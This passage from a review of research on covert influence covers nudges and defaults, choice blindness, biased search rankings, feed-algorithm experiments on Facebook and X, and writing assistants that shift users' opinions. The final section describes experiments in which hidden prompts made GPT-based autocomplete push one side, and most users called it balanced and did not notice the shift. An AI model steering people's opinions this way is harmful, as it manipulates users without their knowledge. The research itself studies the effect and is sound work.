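Critics have suggested instead that someone told "200 people will be saved" may take it to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. Or they may infer from the hopeful wording that the writer favours that option.

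Whatever the explanation, the effect is much more robust than behavioural priming. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found a standardised effect of about 0.6, roughly half the original but still substantial. The same project found no effect from priming people with flags or money. The decision on a claim could therefore depend on whether a summary reads "fails three of the ten criteria" or "meets seven of the ten".

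### How large the effects are

Mertens and colleagues combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies and found that nudges changed behaviour by an average *d* of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62. The effects varied so much that the researchers expected about 15 per cent of nudges to backfire. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that unsuccessful studies have gone unpublished, but the researchers judged this bias to be moderate.

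Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it to be severe. The team included David Shanks, who had criticised research on unconscious influence. They fitted many statistical models to the same data, each with different assumptions about which results go missing, and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average fell to 0.04. They also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study:

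| Type of nudge | Example | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* | Corrected *d*, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Setting a default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For information nudges, the data were about 34 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not. For structural nudges, the data were almost equally likely either way, and the plausible range for the average effect ran from 0.00 to 0.43. The article's title is therefore stronger than its table supports for defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found an average near zero, but they named defaults as an exception to their scepticism.

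Another way to avoid publication bias is to look at trials that nobody selected for publication. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete trial records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for government agencies. They compared 126 of the units' trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The outcome was take-up, such as the share of people who got a vaccination or paid a fine on time. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

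The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge against about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. Their best result was also more than four times as likely to fall just above the threshold for statistical significance as just below it. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos concluded that publication bias could account for the entire gap. In the 2022 published version, they put its share at about 70 per cent and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

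Neither sample is perfect. Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on a research methods blog, points out that one flawed study involving bananas raises the academic average from 6.4 to 8.7. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found what they called suggestive rather than conclusive evidence of selective reporting in the nudge units' data, particularly of missing results in which nudges backfired. Even with a complete list of trials, an analyst can choose which outcome to emphasise.

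More importantly for human review, DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their comparison because the nudge units had tested them in only one trial. The figure of 1.4 points is a good guide to the effect of rewording a letter, but it does not measure the effect of preselecting "refuse".

### What the average hides

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to summarising research on nudging with any single number. The largest effect in the data collected by Mertens and colleagues, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more when the staff served larger portions. Many customers finished their main dish and so ate exactly the same amount, which made the standard deviation very small and *d* very large. For calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.8. Whether a larger portion counts as a nudge is also debatable.

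The post's main argument is about how widely true effects vary between nudges. The corrected analyses put the average near zero, but they also imply a large standard deviation, about 0.3 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.5 in Szaszi and colleagues' model. Yet 91 per cent of the observed effects were positive. Both facts fit the models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve and that researchers did not publish most of the negative half. But it may be that most nudges do almost nothing and a minority do a lot, and the data cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

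Replication Index then calculates that the positive true effects average 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other. These averages mostly reflect how spread out the effects are, since the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages 0.40. The post offers better evidence by analysing the positive results alone. It estimates that 72 per cent of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repetition, but acknowledges that real replications usually do worse.

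Newer and larger syntheses show the same pattern. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined 14 meta-analyses of nudging and found an average *d* of 0.27, which fell to 0.004 after a correction for small studies. The review adds that such corrections can go too far. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) covered 269 meta-analyses, including some of financial incentives, and found an average effect of 0.173, which fell to 0.063 after correction. For climate-related behaviour, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. These syntheses probably share many trials, so they are not independent confirmations.

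On this evidence, a typical nudge has a small effect, and defaults are the most likely exception. A government agency wants to push people in a particular direction, so effects that cancel out are a failure. But for someone checking whether a reviewer's judgement is her own, a push in either direction counts as influence. If true effects average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about half of all nudges have an effect larger than 0.2 in either direction. Researchers have mostly inferred the negative effects in that calculation rather than observed them, so it is a reason to test each screen design, not an estimate of any one design's effect.

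### Knowing about a nudge and resisting it

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, telling people about a default should weaken it.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested whether disclosing a default removes its effect. They used a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Hagmann (2014), in slides also titled *Warning*, shows how the form worked. One goal was to relieve pain even if that meant a shorter life, and another option left the decision to doctors and a chosen representative. The default was listed first, and participants had to enter their initials to change it. The disclosure explained what a default is and that researchers had given two groups forms with different answers already checked. Some participants read this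 before filling in the form, while others read it afterwards and could then revise their answers. The default's effect persisted in both cases, though some of it may have come from the default's position on the list.

Those forms did not affect any patient's care, but Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real payments in a laboratory experiment. A default amount raised contributions to reducing carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. None of these messages detectably changed the default's effect.

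A 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications that compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.23. This advantage is doubtful because it was only 0.04 in preregistered tests and disappeared when Bruns and colleagues included only studies that also had a no-nudge group. Some of the disclosures also included a request to help the researchers running the study.

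The evidence that disclosure does not substantially weaken defaults is better, but narrow. Defaults accounted for 103 of the 117 effects, and only two effects came from field settings. Few of these studies provide much evidence about framing or order, or about professionals whose decisions affect other people.

They also do not show that people tried to resist and failed. Someone who learns about a default and keeps it may agree with it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites a review by Denise de Ridder and colleagues, which concluded that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone disclosed the nudge. To separate agreement from failed resistance, an experimenter would have to ask people to answer as they would have without the default, then compare their answers with those of a group that never had one.

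A person who wants to resist a default needs to know whether it has changed her decision, but she may have no way to tell. Suppose 50 out of 100 caseworkers would refuse a borderline claim on a blank form, and 70 would refuse it when "refuse" is already selected. If the default never pushes anyone towards approval, it caused 20 of the 70 refusals. Even if the office told all 100 caseworkers about the default and gave them these figures, a caseworker who refused would not know whether she was one of the 20. Users would have the same problem if a company disclosed what its chatbot was meant to promote.

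### Defending a choice one did not make

An office might hope to solve this by making the caseworker write down her reasons. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues cast doubt on that safeguard in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). Their experiment had 120 participants, who each went through 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the face he or she found more attractive.
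2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In three of the 15 rounds, a card trick meant that the participant received the rejected face instead.
3. The participant picked up the photograph and, in those rounds and some others, explained the choice while looking at it.

Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. The figure rose to about 26 per cent when the researchers included everyone who later said something had seemed odd. More people noticed when they had unlimited time to look at the pair than when they had two or five seconds, but most swaps still went unnoticed. The researchers called this failure choice blindness.

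The researchers found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain people were when giving reasons for swapped and genuine choices. One man explained a swapped choice by saying that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen was not wearing any. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants who had noticed nothing whether they would have spotted such a swap, and 84 per cent said yes.

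A supervisor cannot tell from a caseworker's justification how she reached her decision, even if the justification is fluent, detailed and confident. If the caseworker confirms a preselected refusal and then explains it with the summary in front of her, she can easily find reasons there, whether or not they led to her decision. Her note is still useful because a colleague can check its claims about the case, for example by opening the medical report to see whether it describes the claimant walking 200 metres unaided. That check tests whether the refusal is justified, but it does not show whether she would have refused without the default.

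The experiment is limited evidence about professional work, because nothing depended on which stranger's face a participant preferred. Some participants may also have noticed a swap but been too polite to mention it. The experiment also doesn't show that people's reasons for their genuine choices are false. A participant might have had a good reason for choosing a face and then forgotten which face it was. Participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues, for example, reported their reasons fairly accurately.

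But higher stakes do not necessarily prevent choice blindness. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. When asked to discuss their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers.

A better interview seems to help people notice swaps. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but in some rounds an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen. In those rounds, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The study was small and needed a skilled interviewer, but it suggests that timing matters. If a caseworker recorded what she noticed in the file and what she concluded from it before any decision appeared on her screen, she could compare that decision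 with her notes.

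## Search rankings and recommendation feeds

A ranking affects what people read before they decide anything, so it acts earlier than a default, which applies to a decision they already face. A search engine may find millions of pages that match a query, and a social network may have thousands of new posts for a user, but people will look at only a few, mostly those near the top.

### From predicted clicks to an order

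The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, describes how the researchers built their feeds:

1. **Collection.** The software gathers new posts and filters out spam and hate speech.
2. **Labelling.** It records features of each post, such as whether it is political or toxic.
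3. **Prediction.** It estimates which posts a particular user is most likely to like, share or otherwise engage with.
4. **Ranking.** It sorts those posts by some rule and displays them in that order.

On a commercial network, the rule is often a weighted sum. If *p*ₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action *k*, and *w*ₖ is the value the company assigns to that action, a post's score is the sum of *w*ₖ*p*ₖ over all the actions. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking an insulting post about a politician and a 2 per cent chance of replying. Using only those two weights:

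- **Photograph:** 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 ≈ 0.08
- **Insult:** 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.28

The feed ranks the insult above the photograph, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. This can happen without anyone at the company having to decide that she should see more insults.

A user's response then becomes data for the next prediction. But people's clicks depend on position as well as interest. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from February 2017 in which the first three search results received 62 per cent of all clicks and the first page 89 per cent. A page can therefore look popular because it was already near the top, and a system trained on clicks may change what people want as well as predict it.

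Users see neither the scores that determine a ranking nor the pages and posts that ranked too low to appear. The items they do see are real pages and posts by real people, so a feed full of arguments about immigration looks like evidence that everyone is arguing about immigration. Experience may also teach people to trust a search engine's top result. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, note that about 86 per cent of searches are for simple facts, for which the top result is nearly always right. They suggest that people carry this trust over to questions such as whether fracking is safe, where the top result may give only one side of the argument.

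### What users know about curation

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom used the site daily. Among other things, they asked participants whether a public post by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook selected which posts they saw. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

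The researchers then showed participants all of their friends' posts next to the ones Facebook had displayed. Many of those who had not known about the filtering were surprised and angry, especially about missing posts from close friends and family. Some had assumed that they didn't see a friend's posts because the two of them weren't close, a belief quoted in the article's title. They had noticed the absence but blamed the wrong cause, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers attributed their choice of stockings to the knit.

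Of the 15 people who knew about the filtering, 12 had compared how often different friends appeared and found the differences suspicious. So an attentive user could work out without technical knowledge that a filter existed.

Later surveys suggest that many people still had a limited understanding of algorithms. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 53 per cent of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. In a Norwegian survey that Anne-Britt Gran and colleagues published in 2021, about 60 per cent of people reported little or no awareness of algorithms. The figures do not form a trend with the earlier findings of Eslami and colleagues, who tested a specific belief in a small local sample, whereas these surveys asked people to rate their own understanding.

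A user can know that software ranks their feed and still not notice what a particular ranking does, such as showing them angrier posts this week than last week's ranking would have.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson tested whether a biased search ranking could change how people vote. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) reports five experiments in two countries, in which biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. For their 2017 replication, Epstein and colleagues recruited 1,200 people online, mostly Americans, and used the British general election of 2015:

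1. Participants read short neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rated both men and said whom they would vote for.
2. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine offering 30 real web pages over five screens. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, another saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Everyone could open the same 30 pages.
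3. They rated the candidates and voted again, and then said whether anything about the search results had bothered them.

In the two biased groups, the number of people who supported the candidate favoured by their ranking rose by 39.0 per cent (confidence interval 34.2 to 43.9), compared with 37.1 per cent in 2015. These are percentage increases in the number of supporters, not percentage points. If 50 out of 100 people had supported the favoured candidate before searching, about 70 would have done so after a quarter of an hour's reading, which is a very large effect.

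Only 8.1 per cent of participants showed awareness of the bias, compared with 8.6 per cent in the earlier experiment. Participants counted as aware if they said that something had bothered them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted" to explain it. The researchers did not ask directly about bias because leading questions produce false reports, and they acknowledge that their figure is a lower limit.

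The 8.1 per cent figure for awareness may be much too low. In another of the 2017 experiments, a banner above the results told participants in the biased groups which candidate the ranking favoured, but only 21.5 per cent of participants counted as aware of the bias. Many people presumably read the banner and were not bothered by the bias, or did not mention it. The 8.1 per cent is therefore weak evidence that nine in ten people missed the bias.

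The people who noticed the slant were no better protected. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent among them, compared with 36.8 per cent among everyone else. Epstein and Li suggest that people may trust computer output too much. But fewer than a hundred people noticed, and they were identified by what they wrote rather than assigned at random, so something other than awareness may explain the difference. For example, careful readers might have been more likely both to spot the slant and to find the arguments convincing. The banner experiment is a better test because the researchers assigned the warning at random. The overall shift fell to 22.1 per cent with the banner, and to 13.8 per cent when a label beside each result also showed which candidate it favoured.

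Epstein and Li extended the method to topics other than elections, using 1,137 Americans who had said they held no strong opinion on the topic:

| Topic | Increase in support for the favoured view | Participants in biased groups who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 30.9% | 50.3% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 17.8% | 28.6% |

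In the experiment on AI, supporters of the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people in the biased groups. The largest shift came on the topic where half of the participants noticed the bias, so the effect does not seem to depend on people missing the bias. The bias can also be hidden deliberately. In 2015 Epstein and Robertson moved a result for the other candidate to near the top of a biased list, and none of the participants then showed awareness of the bias, although their votes still shifted. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper from the same research group, reports a shift of 51.5 per cent from the order of videos on a simulated YouTube.

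### How far the search experiments apply

These experiments probably exaggerate how much a ranking affects real voters. The American participants were choosing between British politicians, though most of them could not vote in Britain, and they rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10. They could not change the query or consult anyone else, and the researchers measured their opinions only immediately afterwards. The rankings were also extreme, with the most slanted page first and the opposing pages last. Epstein and Li accept that their online participants may not be representative and that they did not measure long-term effects, but argue that a real search engine could expose people to similar bias hundreds of times.

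For one experiment in the 2015 study, Discover reports that the researchers recruited eligible voters across India during the 2014 national election, just before the final votes were cast. This setting was more realistic and addressed the complaint about foreign candidates, but the participants still used a mock search engine and stated a preference rather than casting a ballot.

How the effect works is also in doubt. Epstein and Li list 15 works that they say fully or partly replicated it. One of these, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), by Tim Draws and colleagues, is a preregistered study of five debated topics. The search results were balanced overall, but their order was biased to different degrees. People's attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. In exploratory analyses, participants tended to move towards whichever view dominated the pages they had opened.

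This suggests that position has little persuasive power of its own and that rankings influence people mainly by determining what they read. If so, the Americans who read mostly pro-Miliband pages responded to the arguments in front of them, and would have been right to say so, but they had read an unrepresentative selection. The experiments show what a biased search engine could do, and are not evidence that any company has biased its rankings in this way.

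### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers who want to study real feeds usually need the company's cooperation. In the best-known early case, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues withheld some posts containing positive or negative words from the feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a standardised effect of 0.02. The result, published in 2014, became notorious because nobody had told the users about the experiment. The researchers also did not ask users whether they had noticed anything, though an effect that small would have been invisible to any of them. Word counts are also a poor guide to how people felt.

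Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran a much more careful test on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, assigned some consenting users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left others on the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. But after three months the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also left political opinions unchanged.

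Participants knew that they were in a study, and some may have realised that the posts in their feeds now appeared in chronological order. The study mainly measured political attitudes and behaviour, so it does not show how many people noticed the change. Critics led by Chhandak Bagchi have pointed out that Meta temporarily altered its usual algorithm around the election, which may have made the comparison feed less harmful than normal.

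### Moving hostile posts on X

Outside researchers have since found ways to run experiments without a platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) describes this as a way around a serious obstacle. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) used a browser extension that rearranged each participant's X feed before it appeared. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or dislike of the other party's supporters. The extension treated any post showing at least four kinds as hostile.

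In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. Their feeds were unaltered for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day. Each experiment had its own control group with unaltered feeds. Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

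Given the intervals, the true effects could be close to zero, but the two experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which is reassuring. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effects to about three years' change in American partisan feeling. They measured the effects only a day after the experiment, so they may not have lasted.

This study has the best evidence on noticing, because the researchers put the same question to people whose feeds had not changed. They asked whether the extension had affected the participant's experience of X in any way, and 74.2 per cent said that it had not:

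| Experiment | No effect noticed, altered feed | No effect noticed, unaltered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| More hostile posts | 72.9% | 73.7% |

Counting everyone else as having noticed something gives a *d′* of about 0.09 in the experiment with fewer hostile posts and 0.02 in the one with more. Some people reported seeing more political content, but they were spread evenly across the groups. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the wording of people's answers whether their feed had changed, and it did no better than chance. A more direct question might have revealed a little more awareness. But these people knew the software they had installed was part of an experiment on their feed, so they had more reason than most to be suspicious.

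Rearranging the feed had no significant effect on how often they visited, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared, so their behaviour did not reveal the change either. They reported feeling about five points angrier on a 100-point scale when they saw more hostile posts, and about five points less angry when they saw fewer. They might have noticed the anger, but it would have seemed like a reaction to the news.

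### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023. They recruited American users of whom 76 per cent were on X's default algorithmic feed and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. They then paid each person to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some people therefore had the algorithm switched on and others had it switched off. These are the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used:

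| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. A small sample cannot explain the second result, since that comparison had three times as many participants. Neither change affected party identification or hostility towards the other party.

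The researchers found that the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27 per cent of posts against 22) and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent against 27). People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow conservative activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still follows those activists and so keeps seeing their posts.

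The results might also reflect differences between people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study and those who had kept the default. Those who had chosen it were older and better educated, for example, and may have cared more about controlling what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality or other unmeasured differences could still matter.

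Participants in this study knew which feed they were using because the researchers had told them which to select. They may still not have realised that their opinions had changed, but the article reports no measure of this.

### Why the results differ

Length of exposure explains little by itself. Fifteen minutes with a mock search engine produced the largest shift, while three months on a chronological feed produced none. The searchers knew little about the candidates and had no other source of information, but Facebook users in an election year also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites.

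What the researchers changed matters more. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some may cancel out. In the Meta study, people saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility on Facebook, and spent less time seeing either. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, then measured participants' feelings towards the people those posts attacked.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or hostility, but they did find effects on opinions about events then in the news, which people had held for less time. The Meta researchers looked mainly at broader attitudes, so they could have missed a change of this kind.

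Finally, earlier exposure may already have influenced users in the Meta study. They had been on algorithmic feeds before it began, and switching the algorithm off would not have undone the friendships, page follows and opinions they had acquired there. The results from X show that this can happen, so the finding of no effect in 2020 is not good evidence that Facebook's algorithm had never influenced anyone. But the X results do not prove that it had, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and algorithms. Past exposure also does not make people's attitudes unchangeable, since users in Piccardi's experiment warmed towards the other party within a week of seeing fewer hostile posts.

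### What one user could have detected

An attentive user could have worked out that software ranked her feed, as 12 of Eslami's participants did by comparing how often their friends appeared. She could also have recognised a hostile post or a slanted web page when she read it, and visited a friend's own page to look for posts that her feed had left out.

She could not have seen how a different ranking would have changed her feed. A two-degree change in her feelings towards the other party would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad week of news. Even if she had recorded her feelings every day and found that they had cooled, she could not have identified the cause without a control group.

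A user of X can compare the algorithmic feed with the chronological one, but the comparison becomes less informative the longer they use the algorithmic feed, because the algorithm changes the chronological feed too. In a small subsample, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

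## Writing assistants that shift their users' opinions

A writing assistant can influence people while they put their own opinions into words, whereas search engines and feeds influence them through what others have written. The most familiar kind of writing assistant is autocomplete, which suggests in grey text how a sentence might continue. The writer presses a key to accept the suggestion or ignores it and keeps typing. Writers can see every suggestion, so the evidence here concerns visible cues whose influence people do not notice.

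### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, and argued for one side:

1. When the participant paused, the software sent her text to the model with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or, for another group, bad).
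2. It added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow an opinion she had argued strongly.
3. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing it.
4. She could accept it one word at a time, ask for another or keep typing.

The assistants shifted the opinions in people's posts by a standardised effect of about 0.5. They also shifted the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards, though by less. Forty-five per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

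The fastest writers produced the most slanted posts, perhaps because paid participants accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still showed an effect of 0.34 in what they wrote. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant's suggestions.

The main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only at the end of the study. Random assignment should have made these answers similar across the groups, but the assistant had affected them too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some participants had apparently misremembered their earlier views, as had the students who changed their minds about busing.

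### Two follow-up experiments

Several of the same researchers addressed this weakness in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published the results in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

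In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group had autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

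On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written unaided. The average would shift that much if nearly half of them had moved one step, for example from 3 ("not sure") to 4. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional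 ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those of the control group did not.

### What people noticed

About three-quarters of the people who used the biased assistants agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

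In the 2023 experiment, only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. However, the people who agreed were more likely to say that it had inspired or changed their argument (34 per cent compared with about 20 per cent). They had also accepted more of its text, so they may have judged its influence by how many of its words were in their post.

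These figures probably overstate how many people missed the bias. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two questions, so someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good way to answer. The control groups had no assistant to rate, so there is no baseline for calculating a *d′*, unlike for the rearranged feeds on X. Still, people who thought the assistant was fair had little reason to guard against it.

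Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected that telling people about the bias would help. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately after it, but neither measure reduced the shift in opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the researchers divided participants equally among control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, each group had about 274 people. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiment would very likely have detected the effect of a warning that removed the whole shift, but it might have missed the effect of one that removed a fifth of it.

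A warning also has the same limit as a disclosed default, because a user who knows which view the assistant's suggestions favor still does not know what she would have written without them.

### Why opinions might move

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), an earlier version of the article, concluded that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain their influence. If people had simply been convinced by arguments they had not considered, which is the simplest explanation, the list of arguments should have worked as well as the autocomplete. Learning from such arguments is ordinary persuasion, even if the selection is one-sided.

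That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is imperfect. People read the list once, before they started writing. The suggestions appeared one at a time, fitted to the sentence in progress, when the writer was looking for something to say. People may have paid more attention to the suggestions for that reason.

Another explanation is that people come to believe what they write. Psychologists explain this in two ways. In cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when what they have written differs from what they think, so they change what they think. In self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from what they write, much as an outside observer would. If either theory is right, the shift in opinion should depend on how much the assistant changed the writer's text.

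About 30 per cent of participants in the first 2026 experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci says, more ambiguously, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which might mean only that the average shift remained when the analysis included them. If their opinions did shift, it is unlikely to be because people unusually sympathetic to the assistant's view chose to accept nothing, since in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less.

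A third explanation, which psychologists call biased scanning, is that the suggestions changed which considerations came to mind. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people right after they had written with an opinionated assistant, replaying the session on screen. Many said the suggestions interrupted them before they had worked out what to say. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than thinking of their own point. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could reject or change anything.

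Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the analysis accounted for suggested text they had accepted directly. Some of this correlation may arise because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying.

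The evidence suggests that opinions shift partly because people write alongside the suggestions, not only because of the information in them. Biased scanning is the most natural explanation for a shift in people who accepted no suggestions, but the evidence cannot separate it from self-perception. A rejected suggestion can still change what someone writes next, and she may then infer her opinion from what she wrote. An experiment could isolate the effect of writing by having other people watch a replay of a participant's session without writing anything. It could test for biased scanning by asking writers to list arguments for the other side before giving their opinion, and checking whether the shift shrank.

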